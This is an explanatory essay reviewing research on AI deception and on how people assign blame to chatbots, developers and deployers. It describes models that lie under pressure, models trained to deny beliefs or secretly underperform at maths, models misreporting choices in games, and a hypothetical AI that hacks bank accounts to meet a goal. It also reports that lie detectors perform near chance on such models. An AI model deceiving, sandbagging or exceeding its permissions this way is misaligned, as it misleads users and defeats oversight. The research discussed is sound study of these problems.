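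| Where did the strategy come from? | No strategy to explain | Probably training on ratings | The incentive came from the instructions; the idea of omitting the warning could come from training |

Version B shows how this approach differs from the functional definitions that philosophers took from biology. Shkolnikov looks for what drives the answer now. On a functional account, what matters is why training favoured the behaviour. Version B can therefore count as deceptive if its answers fooled the people who rated them during training, even though the customer's false belief serves no purpose now. If the raters would have given the same ratings knowing the answers were false, training rewarded pleasantness, and the false beliefs were a side effect. One could test this by giving raters the correct drug information and seeing whether their ratings drop.

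### Evidence that a model represents the truth

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers thought they were close to conversing with another species. The chimpanzee Washoe had signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, take the risk of scheming seriously. But they criticise researchers for relying on anecdotes, leaving out control conditions and using words such as "pretending" and "willing" that the results do not support.

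They call an agent deceptive only if it misleads another with false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. They advise caution with the word when an experiment cannot establish both. They discuss a study in which a model, acting as an assistant at an electric-vehicle company, wrote flattering comments about the company on request. When auditors asked about unethical requests, the model did not mention this one, and the researchers called that spontaneous deception. But the model may not have classed the request as unethical, in which case it was not hiding an answer it represented as accurate.

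This condition is stricter than most of the definitions above, and would exclude Michael, who had no accurate view of the bridge. But it picks out the cases that most resemble human deceit, and researchers have begun to test for it. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) questioned 30 models on 1,500 examples. In each example, one prompt pressured the model to state a falsehood, for instance in a press statement. Other prompts asked about the same fact neutrally three times, and sometimes added indirect questions to check that the answers were consistent. Ren and colleagues recorded a lie if the model's neutral answers agreed with each other but contradicted its statement under pressure. Among the ten leading models they list, the lying rate ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power tended to give more accurate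 neutral answers, but they were not more honest.

These models are old, so the method matters more than the ranking. It can distinguish a false statement made from ignorance from one that contradicts the model's measured belief, which no single output can do. By this method version A would not count as a lie, and version B would if a customer's wish for reassurance counts as pressure. But Ren and colleagues' definition of lying requires an intention that the hearer believe the statement, and they built that intention into the scenarios without checking whether the models had it. They also measured belief in a separate exchange, so a model's right answer to a neutral question does not prove that this answer played any part when the model gave the wrong one.

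To check their labels, Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o's statements, removed the pressure and asked whether it had lied. Its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of cases. One of Shkolnikov's experiments gives a reason not to rely on such answers. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". At that point every run contained exactly the same text, so the choice could not differ between runs. Yet when the models were asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. A model can report a past choice it never made, so a chatbot's later confession that it "knew" the medicines were dangerous proves little about its earlier state.

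In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), also of the AI Security Institute, count a false statement as a lie if the model believes it false, and they don't require intent. Researchers often test lie detectors on models trained to say false things. That training may only teach a model to say them automatically, or it may change what the model believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as some other colour. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these models and found limited evidence that the models held beliefs contradicting what they said.

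They then trained 13 models of their own with beliefs they could check. One kind treats the user as female but denies having any information about the user's gender. Its written reasoning includes both that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this. When it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb. Translation was a useful check because the model had to use the belief without being asked about it. On new indirect questions like this, the models built on Qwen 3.5 27B behaved as intended in 60% of cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 27B in 78%. Models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to secretly underperform at mathematics mentioned doing so in their reasoning on 94% of new problems.

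This is good evidence that a model can use a piece of information in one task while denying it in another. It does not show how often ordinary chatbots do so, because Cooney and colleagues trained these models to behave this way. Their results also suggest that nobody can yet detect this behavior reliably. They tested three detectors that rely on a model's internal activity or on the probabilities it gives to words, using a scale on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt had told the model to lie, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on the specially trained models. A detector that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had used that same reasoning to verify the beliefs.

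Asking the model directly about its confidence takes fewer resources. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had three models rate each answer from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to be true and how firmly they could defend it. When models followed an instruction to answer falsely, the average rating for truth was at most 0.115, while the average for defensibility ranged from 0.212 to 0.521. Adding an instruction to report the highest confidence they could justify raised the defensibility rating but hardly changed the truth rating. But some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a message contained a female name rated their false answers about 0.85 for truth. Those outputs resemble the nurse's sincere mistake more than a lie. Asad and colleagues stress that the ratings are self-reports and do not verify what a model believes.

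### Is the model only playing a part?

A model may not be the right thing to call a deceiver even if it represents the truth while stating a falsehood. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chatbot is best understood as playing characters, with no true voice of its own behind them. On this view, it has no literal beliefs but can play a character who has them. If it plays a helpful assistant and its information is out of date, it will say false things as a well-meaning person might. If the prompt or conversation calls for a deceptive character, it will say false things as a liar might, but the lie belongs to the character. Summerfield and colleagues similarly compare a model to an actor playing a gangster, whose threats on stage tell us little about what the actor wants or will do after the show.

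Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, warn that researchers tend to treat a deceptive output as a trait of the whole model when it may depend on a particular context. They favour the role-play description because it directs attention to things developers can change, such as the training data and the later stages of training.

But a theatre audience knows that a gangster's threats are part of the play, whereas the pharmacy's customer takes the chatbot's answer as advice and may swallow the tablets. If an actor stood behind a real pharmacy counter and gave customers false advice in character, people would still call it deception. Park and colleagues argue more generally that settling the definition will be little comfort if AI systems keep spreading false beliefs and eroding trust.

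Definitions that leave out intention can also predict behaviour. Taylor and Bergen had 18 models play simple games in which each player chooses A or B. The model made its choice privately and then sent the other player a message in its own words. No prompt told the models to deceive. In one game a player could win only at the other's expense, so a false message might help it win. In another, nobody could win any points. Eleven of the 18 models misreported their choice significantly more often in the competitive game. Eleven also did so more often when the other player had not yet chosen, because only then could a false message influence that player's choice. Adding the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" reduced misreporting in eight models.

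Only four models misreported more in the competitive game than in one where both players could do well together, and sensitivity to payoffs remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons in only four. Still, someone could have predicted from the incentives where many of the models would send false messages, without knowing anything about their inner states. Taylor and Bergen say that their results do not bear on whether the models schemed intentionally or consciously.

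Intention might still matter for predicting what a system will do. Tarsney suggests that a system that intends to deceive may mislead people in a wider range of circumstances than one that does not. A chatbot with a habit of reassuring worried customers should be harmless to customers who ask neutrally, but one that pursued sales by whatever means worked might find new ways to mislead customers after the pharmacy had corrected the first.

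### Does a functional finding support a moral conclusion?

Meeting a functional definition of deception does not show that the model did anything wrong. A firefly that lures its prey meets such a definition too, and nobody blames it. Blaming the chatbot would also require showing that it is a moral agent, which none of the experiments above tested. Tarsney, who wants stricter standards of honesty for AI systems than for people, explicitly leaves open whether a system could be blameworthy for deceiving someone.

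The finding can still support a moral conclusion about people when combined with facts about them. If a chatbot reliably gives worried customers false reassurance, the pharmacy can discover this by testing and stop it. A pharmacy that knows about the pattern and leaves the chatbot running can fairly be criticised in a way that it couldn't be after a single unforeseeable error. That criticism rests on what the pharmacy knew and could have done, so it would be just as strong if the researcher had called the pattern "misleading" instead of "deceptive".

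## Do people blame a machine that lies, and should they?

A customer who feels deceived may blame the chatbot as well as the pharmacy. Kneer tested whether people blame machines for lying in an experiment whose method he registered in advance. Participants read about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. Some read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot able to make its own decisions. Ken knows that the manager, Mary, does paperwork in her office on Monday afternoons and doesn't want to be disturbed. When a guest asks to see her, Ken thinks she is in her office but says she is not in the hotel. She is in her office in one version of the story, but in the other she has just left the hotel without Ken knowing, so his statement is accidentally true.

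Kneer recruited 399 people and analysed the answers of 333. When Ken's statement was false, 92% said he had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants also rated how much blame Ken deserved, from 1 to 7, and blamed him less when his statement turned out to be true. Their ratings for the human and the robot did not differ significantly, whether the statement was true or false.

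In every version, roughly three quarters of participants or more thought Ken intended to deceive the guest. When the statement was false, the share who called it a lie was about ten percentage points higher than the share who thought Ken intended to deceive. So a few people seem to have called it a lie without seeing the intention that the traditional definition requires.

Kneer concludes that the ordinary concept of lying applies to robots as it does to people. But his story includes Ken's thoughts, which a chatbot's customers cannot observe, and leaves little doubt that Ken means to mislead the guest. The results show that people blame a machine when they attribute a belief and an intention to it, but not that the word "lie" creates the blame, because every participant was asked about both lying and blame. Testing the word's effect requires changing the wording while keeping the facts fixed,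 as some experiments do, including one with mock jurors.

### Equally wrong, but less to blame

Ken's lie does the guest little harm. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) used a story in which the harm could be serious. Jarvis manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. In some versions the season is dry and many people nearby fall ill, while in others rain washes the fertiliser away and nobody does. Each participant read one of the twelve versions, and 513 of the 614 people recruited remained after exclusions.

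Participants separately rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. Their ratings of wrongness depended mostly on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and hardly at all on whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot. Blame also depended mostly on knowledge, and they blamed the company about as much as the employee. But when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than either.

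Participants even blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when it harmed nobody, whereas humans tend to get more blame when things turn out badly. The difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't, so the result needs replication. Stuart and Kneer's preferred explanation is that serious harm makes people look past the robot for a human who is really responsible.

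Stuart and Kneer tested whether people are speaking loosely when they say that a robot "knew" something. They asked participants how far they agreed with four descriptions: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information and that Jarvis was aware. Participants did not favour the more cautious wordings for the robot any more than for the employee. Participants may have been imagining a humanlike robot from the future, though, and Stuart and Kneer suggest testing this with a plainer description of the machine.

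### Sharing the blame with people

Both stories focus on one agent, but real systems have programmers and companies behind them. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) studied how people divide responsibility among those involved, using stories based on real incidents, such as an AI that put high-status people first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines. In the first study, 180 participants assigned an average of 40.5% of the responsibility to the programmer, 34.8% to the company, 16.9% to the government and 7.8% to the AI. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI, including awareness, planning and feelings, gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

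Joo then tried to change how much of a mind people attributed to the AI. In the second study, some of the 163 participants read that the AI was Tay, a tall thirty-year-old man who had a dog and liked *Star Wars*. Participants rated the AI's fault and the company's fault separately, from 1 to 7. The description raised the AI's average rating from 2.36 to 3.03. It did not lower the company's average, which was 5.63 without the description and 6.04 with it, and that difference was not significant.

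In the third study, 101 people again divided up 100% of the blame, and a humanlike description raised the AI's share from 5.8% to 10.2% while the company's fell from 29.5% to 23.2%. Both changes only just passed a one-sided significance test. The description reduced the company's blame only when the shares had to add up to 100%, so that any extra blame for the AI had to come out of someone else's share. The results are therefore weak evidence that people blame companies less when they see a mind in a machine.

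None of Joo's stories involves a chatbot giving a false answer. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (*Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, 2025) surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States who had reported receiving deceptive responses. "Banal" deception means false or misleading output that works through people's ordinary habits of trust, without any intention on the machine's part. The term is broad enough to include oversimplification, the most common type, which 53.6% of the users reported.

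When asked who was responsible, 50.5% of the users chose ChatGPT's designers or creators, 21.4% chose ChatGPT itself and 10% chose users. Zhan and colleagues then interviewed twelve of them. Nine said that ChatGPT has no consciousness and does not deceive intentionally, so it should not be held responsible. One said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." Only one interviewee held ChatGPT solely responsible, because he had dealt directly with it and nobody else.

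Most of these users accepted the description "deceptive" without blaming the chatbot. This counts against the idea that the word always leads people to blame the machine. It does not rule out a smaller effect, because Zhan and colleagues did not ask a comparison group the same question about "inaccurate" responses. Some of the 21.4% might have chosen differently if they had been asked that version.

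### Why the results conflict

An AI received 7.8% of the responsibility in one study, but more blame than its user in another. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a user who asks an AI to make money, which the AI does by hacking bank accounts. On separate scales from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and the user 45.

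Carro and Lagnado then varied who decided on the crime, and swapped the roles of the human and the AI. These were the average blame ratings:

| What happened | Blame for the one who gave the instruction | Blame for the one who hacked |
|---|---|---|
| A human tells an AI to hack the accounts | Human: 87 | AI: 47 |
| An AI tells a human to hack the accounts | AI: 57 | Human: 87 |
| A human asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | Human: 50 | AI: 74 |
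| An AI asks for money, and the human decides to hack | AI: 26 | Human: 94 |

An AI that decides to hack gets more blame than the user who innocently asked it for money (74 against 50), but less than a human who makes the same decision (94). Whether researchers find that people blame an AI more or less can therefore depend on whether they compare it with the other people in the story or with a human in the same role. Stuart and Kneer made the second comparison and also found that people blame the AI less.

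That does not explain why Joo's participants gave the AI so little blame. A likelier reason is that the AI seemed less independent in Joo's stories. In Carro and Lagnado's story, the AI chose to commit a crime to reach an innocent goal, whereas Joo's AIs mostly did an assigned job badly. When the user ordered the hacking instead, the AI's rating fell to 47. Asking participants to divide up 100% of the blame is not the whole reason, since the AI also scored far below the company when Joo used separate scales. Joo's mention of programmers and companies is not enough to explain the result either. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests before release, participants blamed the user less but the AI about as much as before.

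People also disagree about whether a machine can be blamed at all. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants who thought it possible to blame a machine blamed the AI about as much as its designer and its user. An average blame rating can therefore combine people who blame the machine heavily with people who think a machine can't be blamed, and it will depend on how many of each are in the sample.

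Small changes in description can reverse a result. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, described an office assistant who deliberately downloads malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. Participants judged an unnamed chatbot assistant more harshly than an unnamed human one. When the assistant was named Ezal and described only as an "AI" or a "human", they judged the AI less harshly. The study measured how likely people thought the assistant was to behave immorally, which is not quite blame. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) did measure blame, and its participants blamed robots that gave moral advice more than humans who gave the same advice. Kneer's finding of no difference is one result among several, and it may depend on details of the hotel story.

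If these patterns carry over to the pharmacy, customers who know only that the answer was false (version A) will mostly blame people, as the users in Zhan and colleagues' study did. Customers who learn that the chatbot had the warning and that its written reasoning mentioned leaving it out (version C) may treat it more like Ken. Much of the difference between the two groups would come from what they heard about the machine's apparent knowledge and purpose, whichever verb a reporter chose.

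### Could a machine deserve blame?

People could be wrong to blame machines, however readily they do it. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot deserve blame, in roughly these steps:

1. An agent deserves blame only for acts that express its commitments, which it can answer for, justify or disown. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend has acted in this way. Someone who injures a friend during an epileptic seizure has not.
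2. Having commitments requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and an ability to regard its acts as its own.
3. A language model has neither, so it cannot deserve blame.

Keshet illustrates the second step with a thermometer. Its reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks that a model's sentences likewise get their meaning from the people who read them, and that the partly random selection of each piece of text is not a choice.

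Keshet is right about randomness, since nobody thinks a coin decides how to land. The third step is harder to establish from the mechanism alone. A cell-by-cell description of a pharmacist's brain would not mention commitments either, yet she has them. Keshet also describes training as learning to predict human text, without sampling the model's own output, which leaves out the later training on ratings of the model's answers. That later training does not make the model a moral agent, because ratings are not commitments, but it does make the model less like a thermometer.

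The deeper disagreement is over what moral agency is. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps. One holds that a sufficiently complex system could be a moral agent if it had the right capacities, such as rationality and normative judgement. The other denies that current systems qualify, because they lack consciousness or moral understanding, or because they act in accordance with reasons but not for those reasons. Some of Taylor and Bergen's models misreported their choices less often after a reminder that lying is wrong. The first camp might take this as an early sign that the models respond to moral reasons. The second could reply that the reminder simply made honest messages more probable. Since both camps can accept the result, more results like it are unlikely to settle the dispute.

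Another objection to blaming machines is that blame cannot hurt them. If blaming is a way of harming, and nothing can harm an AI system, then nobody can really blame one. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, attribute versions of this argument to several writers, including Robert Sparrow and John Danaher. They reject its conclusion but agree that blame cannot give today's systems what they "deserve" by making them suffer. These systems plausibly feel no pain, and it is unclear whether they have interests that blame could harm.

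False accusations wrong people partly because they hurt them and damage their lives. If a chatbot has nothing to lose, calling it a liar may be inaccurate, but it isn't unfair to the chatbot. Any unfairness falls on people, such as an engineer whom readers take to have built a liar, or a customer who directs her complaint at a chatbot that cannot compensate her. Joo points out that having nothing to lose also makes AI a convenient target, since accusing it carries little risk of harming an innocent person. If a future system could suffer from blame, falsely calling it a liar could be unfair to it.

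### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that even if a machine cannot deserve blame, it may be unfair to blame the people behind it instead. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator is responsible for what a machine does. But Matthias held that nobody can in principle predict the future behaviour of a machine that keeps learning, and that it is wrong to hold people responsible for what they could not predict. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible. Sparrow raised a similar worry about autonomous weapons, which might commit an atrocity that no commander or programmer could have foreseen.

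A pharmacy can deserve blame for its chatbot's false answers even if it could not predict each one. It may not know which customer will get a false answer, or in what words, and still know that the chatbot sometimes gives false reassurance. Similarly, someone who leaves a loose step on a staircase can deserve blame for a fall without knowing who will fall or when. A real responsibility gap requires a kind of harm that reasonable testing would not have revealed and that nobody had a duty to guard against. Version B does not create such a gap, because testing could reveal the false reassurance.

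Carro and Lagnado's participants reasoned in much the same way. They judged the developer to be a major cause of the hacking despite its distance from the crime, whether it had ignored security test results or never run the tests. Their judgements show that people readily hold a human party responsible for an act it did not choose or specifically foresee, though this doesn't prove that developers deserve blame.

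Some harms may still leave a responsibility gap, where it seems someone should be to blame but nobody is. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* reports that critics have asked whether the standard examples are gaps or just accidents, for which nobody need be to blame, and argues that chatbots create more convincing gaps than weapons do. This might be because speakers usually vouch for what they say. If a pharmacist says "these are safe together", the customer can ask her to defend the claim. When a pharmacy's chatbot produces the same sentence, it is less clear who has vouched for it, since nobody at the pharmacy wrote it or read it before the customer did.

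Even if this leaves a gap in blame, somebody can still be accountable, as Replit was for its coding agent. Accountability is harder to establish when a system has no identifiable operator. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests developing ways to make such a system answer for harm directly, or to hold a connected party accountable, for instance an owner whom somebody manages to trace. Christian List, a philosopher whom Altehenger and Menges discuss, proposes backing an AI system's responsibility with assets or insurance, so that the system or its legal representatives could pay compensation. Neither arrangement requires the machine to deserve blame, just as an insurer can pay compensation without having done anything wrong.

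### Blame as a tool

Altehenger and Menges think it can make sense to blame an AI system even if it is not blameworthy. Blaming people can change their behaviour, start a conversation about what went wrong, register a protest and signal which norms the blamer accepts. They argue that if blaming machines would still do enough of this, people have some reason to do it, though other considerations could outweigh that reason.

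Protest is their most persuasive example. Suppose a self-driving car prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety. Pedestrians who condemn the car stand up for themselves and show others that their safety matters, whether or not the car understands. People condemn dead slaveholders for similar reasons, although the slaveholders will never hear it.

The comparison is imperfect, because the slaveholders were moral agents who deserved condemnation when they were alive. They can no longer reply, but the accusation is still true. The car may not be something that can deserve condemnation at all. Pedestrians could also protest just as loudly against the manufacturer, which set the car's priorities or failed to check them, and can change them.

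Changing behaviour looks like a better reason to blame a machine, because developers could use people's complaints as training data. Altehenger and Menges suggest that a well-designed system would take correction better than people do, since it would not get defensive or blame someone else. But blame is a poor training signal for deception. A customer who believes the chatbot's false reassurance won't complain about it, so training would punish only the lies people detect, and the system could learn to mislead them in ways they don't notice. Stuart and Kneer give another reason for caution. If people do blame robots less when the harm is worse, a robot that learned from their blame might learn to prefer the more harmful risks.

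Blaming machines may also make it harder to hold people responsible. *Who is responsible?* (2025) cites the philosopher Dina Babushkina's view that robots have "quasi-responsibilities at best", which do not free humans from blame, and agrees with her that blaming robots could threaten our moral practices. Kneer similarly worries that if people blame robots for lying, those who use robots for deceptive marketing or political smears may seem less blameworthy than they are. Altehenger and Menges can accept all this, because they claim only that there is some reason to blame machines. That reason looks weak when a chatbot misleads someone and the company that runs it can hear the complaint.

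### Partial agents and wrong answers

Moral agency may come in degrees. On Altehenger and Menges's account, an agent of any kind needs only states that represent how things are, states that work like goals, and a capacity to act on both. They think many AI systems already meet this standard. Toddlers and many animals do too, and it is at least an open question whether they can deserve blame. If a three-year-old eats some cake and says she didn't, she has lied, but her parents will probably correct her without blaming her as they would an adult. If an AI system were a partial agent of this kind, people could say that it lied and still blame it very little.

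The example of companies suggests that an agent need not resemble a human to deserve more than this. Stuart and Kneer's participants blamed a company as much as a person, although a company has no single mind. But a company contains people who can recognise moral considerations and change what it does, and a chatbot on its own does not. The comparison therefore supports blaming the pharmacy more strongly than it supports blaming its chatbot.

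People can also judge what a machine produces without judging the machine. Keshet allows that people can assess a model's outputs against moral standards even though the model is not responsible for them. Stuart and Kneer's participants did something similar when they rated the robot's action just as wrong as the employee's but blamed the robot less. Calling the action "wrong" still involved an assumption about knowledge, because participants considered it wrong only when Jarvis knew about the pollution. This fits Malle's finding about "morally wrong" and intentional acts.

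A customer who doesn't want to assume anything about what the chatbot knew can say instead that its answer fell below the standard for advice about medicines. This applies to both version A, where the model had no correct information, and version C, where it had the warning. The pharmacy is responsible for meeting that standard because it chose to give advice through the chatbot.

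## Does the wording move blame away from the people responsible?

The pharmacy has to answer for its chatbot's advice whichever verb a reporter chooses, but readers may not see it that way. A headline like "Chatbot lied to customer" leaves the pharmacy out, and critics of humanlike language worry that such wording lets companies off lightly. Their argument has three steps:

1. Words such as "lied" and "decided" make readers see the machine as an agent with beliefs and intentions of its own.
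2. Readers who see the machine as an agent blame it.
3. The more they blame the machine, the less they blame its developer, which built it, and its deployer, which offers it to the public.

In the pharmacy case, the deployer is the pharmacy. The argument depends on all three steps, and moderate effects at each step can combine into a small overall effect. Suppose the word "lied" made one reader in five see the chatbot as an agent, half of those readers blamed it, and half of those then blamed the pharmacy less. Only one reader in twenty would blame the pharmacy less because of the word. These numbers are invented, but they show why evidence for the first step is not enough.

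### The argument for blame-shifting

*Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, makes the most practical version of the argument. It accepts that humanlike language may do no harm in everyday conversation, and is mainly concerned with policy. The phrase "AI makes a decision" describes two events as one: a system generates an output, and a person or institution decides to use it. People also choose the training data, the objectives and the setting in which the system runs. Saying that a system "decided" something makes responsibility look less clear than saying that a company "configured, tested, and deployed a model with known limitations".

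In version C of the pharmacy case, the chatbot has the warning and leaves it out. "The chatbot decided to withhold the warning" may be a fair summary of its written reasoning, but it omits that somebody wrote instructions rewarding sales. The philosopher Jan Wasserziehr similarly argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that the more people humanise these systems, the more easily their creators can dodge responsibility.

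Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, treats anthropomorphism as a fallacy that can be either a factual error, as in "My car is angry at me," or a conclusion drawn from too little evidence, as in "The robot is friendly because it waved at me." She thinks the most serious error of this kind is to credit AI with humanlike agency, since current systems plausibly lack the beliefs and desires that explain intentional action. A moral judgement that rests on this error is unfounded. If quick, automatic processes drive much of moral judgement, as the psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued, then humanlike wording could influence even people who would reject it on reflection.

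Placani makes a weaker claim than Brookings. She holds that anthropomorphism distorts how people reach a moral judgement, but not necessarily the judgement itself. Someone could blame the pharmacy as much as it deserves and still have reasoned badly. Experiments on who gets the blame therefore cannot refute her claim, though they do provide evidence on whether companies escape some of the blame they would otherwise get.

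Experiments suggest that wording can affect how people assign blame. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, describe one in which some participants read that Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle" and ignited the tablecloth. Others read that the candle toppled and the tablecloth ignited as she reached for the napkin. The first group blamed her more and held her liable for more money, and other researchers later replicated the result. Similar changes in grammar have led people to hold radon gas more responsible for the harm it does.

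Verbs of speech may have a similar effect. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" puts ChatGPT in the grammatical role of an intentional speaker. They doubt that grammar alone causes people to see a mind in a machine, but think it could reinforce the tendency. Fluent conversation gives a strong impression of a mind, so a customer who has talked to the pharmacy's chatbot may already think of it as an agent before reading any headline about it.

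### Does humanlike wording change what people think?

One direct test, which covered a wide range of opinions about AI, found little sign that the wording moves blame away from the people responsible. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 815 people in the United States with no background in computer science. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products. Hou and colleagues had edited the articles into a humanlike version and a plain one. For example, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do" in the humanlike version, or "the mechanisms behind them" in the plain one.

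The other 97 participants read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that a single reading session could change anyone's opinion.

Before and after reading, everyone answered questions on topics such as whether humans might lose control of AI and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. They also read short stories in which AI contributed to harm, and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. In one story, a restaurant's chatbot gives incorrect allergy information and a customer has a life-threatening reaction.

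Hou and colleagues reported their results as Bayes factors, which here show how many times more probable the data are if the wording had no effect than if it had some effect. They treated factors below 3 as inconclusive. With both technologies combined, twelve of the thirteen measures favoured no effect, and the other, on whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

The results for responsibility were less uniform when Hou and colleagues analysed the two technologies separately. These are the Bayes factors in favour of no effect:

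| Who was responsible | Language models | Recommendation systems | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 2.64 (inconclusive) | 1.55 (inconclusive) | 6.67 |
| Developer or deployer | 4.91 | 3.63 | 6.36 |
| AI system | 2.82 (inconclusive) | 4.33 | 7.32 |

The results for developers matter most for the blame-shifting argument, and they favour no effect for both technologies. On a scale from 1 (most responsible) to 3 (least), the developer's average rank moved towards less responsible by 0.03 after the humanlike articles about language models and by 0.04 after the plain ones. But a Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expect if there is one. When Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis expecting effects half as large, the factor for developers of language models fell from 4.91 to 2.60, which is inconclusive. The study therefore provides good evidence against a sizeable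 effect but much weaker evidence against a small one.

Rankings can also miss shifts in blame. Suppose a participant would give the developer 60% of the responsibility, the user 30% and the AI 10%, and after reading would change this to 45%, 35% and 20%. The developer's share has fallen by a quarter, but the ranking is the same.

The alarming articles don't resolve this doubt. They made participants view AI's effect on society less favourably and lowered their confidence in safety testing, so one session can change some opinions. But the evidence favoured no change in how participants ranked the responsibility of developers and users, and was inconclusive for the AI system. Hou and colleagues therefore did not show that any text could shift these rankings, which may be hard to change through reading.

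More importantly, the experiment did not test "lie" or "deceive". Neither word appears in the humanlike or plain articles, and the chatbot in the allergy story gives "incorrect information". The alarming articles do discuss deception, including in a passage about CICERO, a Meta program that made false promises to its allies in the board game Diplomacy. But no group read the same passage in plainer words, so we can't learn anything about the wording from its effect.

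A study of trust had a similar result. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people either humanlike or plain descriptions of fictitious AI products. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products with humanlike descriptions. Trust seemed to depend more on the combination of product type and kind of humanlike wording. Trust is different from blame, though, and someone could trust a product less because its maker described it as having a mind.

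Other experiments did change how people saw AI. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 people to watch either no video or one of three videos, each about five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos shared an introduction, a conclusion and an explanation of how the models learn from data. Participants then rated how far language models have each of forty mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

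People who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, and Chen and colleagues replicated the result nine months later in a second study with 604 people. In that study, the machine video also made participants less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. Both studies measured beliefs, trust and reliance but not blame, so the results support the first step of the argument but do not test the other two.

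The two sets of results may be compatible. Hou and colleagues changed the verbs in articles but kept the message the same, and they suggest that readers respond more to substance than to style. Chen and colleagues gave one group a different message, that language models are complex enough to be social partners.

Using "lied" arguably changes the message more than the style. A reader who sees "thinks" where another article has "processes" learns little about what happened. But "the chatbot lied" means, on the traditional definition, that the chatbot believed one thing and said another on purpose. A reader who had assumed an ordinary error would now understand the event differently, and wrongly if the model had no correct information. The weak effect of humanlike verbs in general is therefore a poor guide to the effect of "lied".

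### Does the company get less blame?

Kneer's experiment with the hotel robot showed that people will blame a machine when they think it intends to deceive. It is harder to establish that blaming the machine reduces blame on the company, because people can blame both.

Petersen and Almor tested the whole argument more directly than anyone else here. They analysed answers from 122 students who had read about Dr. A.I., a chatbot made by the company Health A.I. In the story, the chatbot recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people who followed the advice ended up in hospital, and one person died. The agent version said that Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. The instrument version used a passive sentence, saying that the recommendation was "generated" by Dr. A.I. The students rated how responsible the company, the AI and the patients were on a scale from 1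 to 100.

On average, the company scored 72.1 in the agent version and 69.3 in the instrument version. That difference is small and is the opposite of what the argument predicts. The AI's average was almost the same in both, at 49.9 and 49.1.

Petersen and Almor nevertheless conclude that the agent version led students to hold the company less responsible. They base this on a regression that accounted for students' self-reported experience with AI. They preferred the regression because many ratings bunched at 0, 50 and 100, which makes averages less informative. They also found that only students with little experience held the AI more responsible in the agent version.

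That is a fair reason, but the medians for the company hardly differed either (72 and 71). When a regression lets the effect of wording vary with experience, the figure for wording alone can apply to people at one level of experience rather than the whole group. Also, only the agent version called the recommendation an error, so the stories differed in more than grammar. The study is too small and its results too mixed to show that companies benefit from agent wording.

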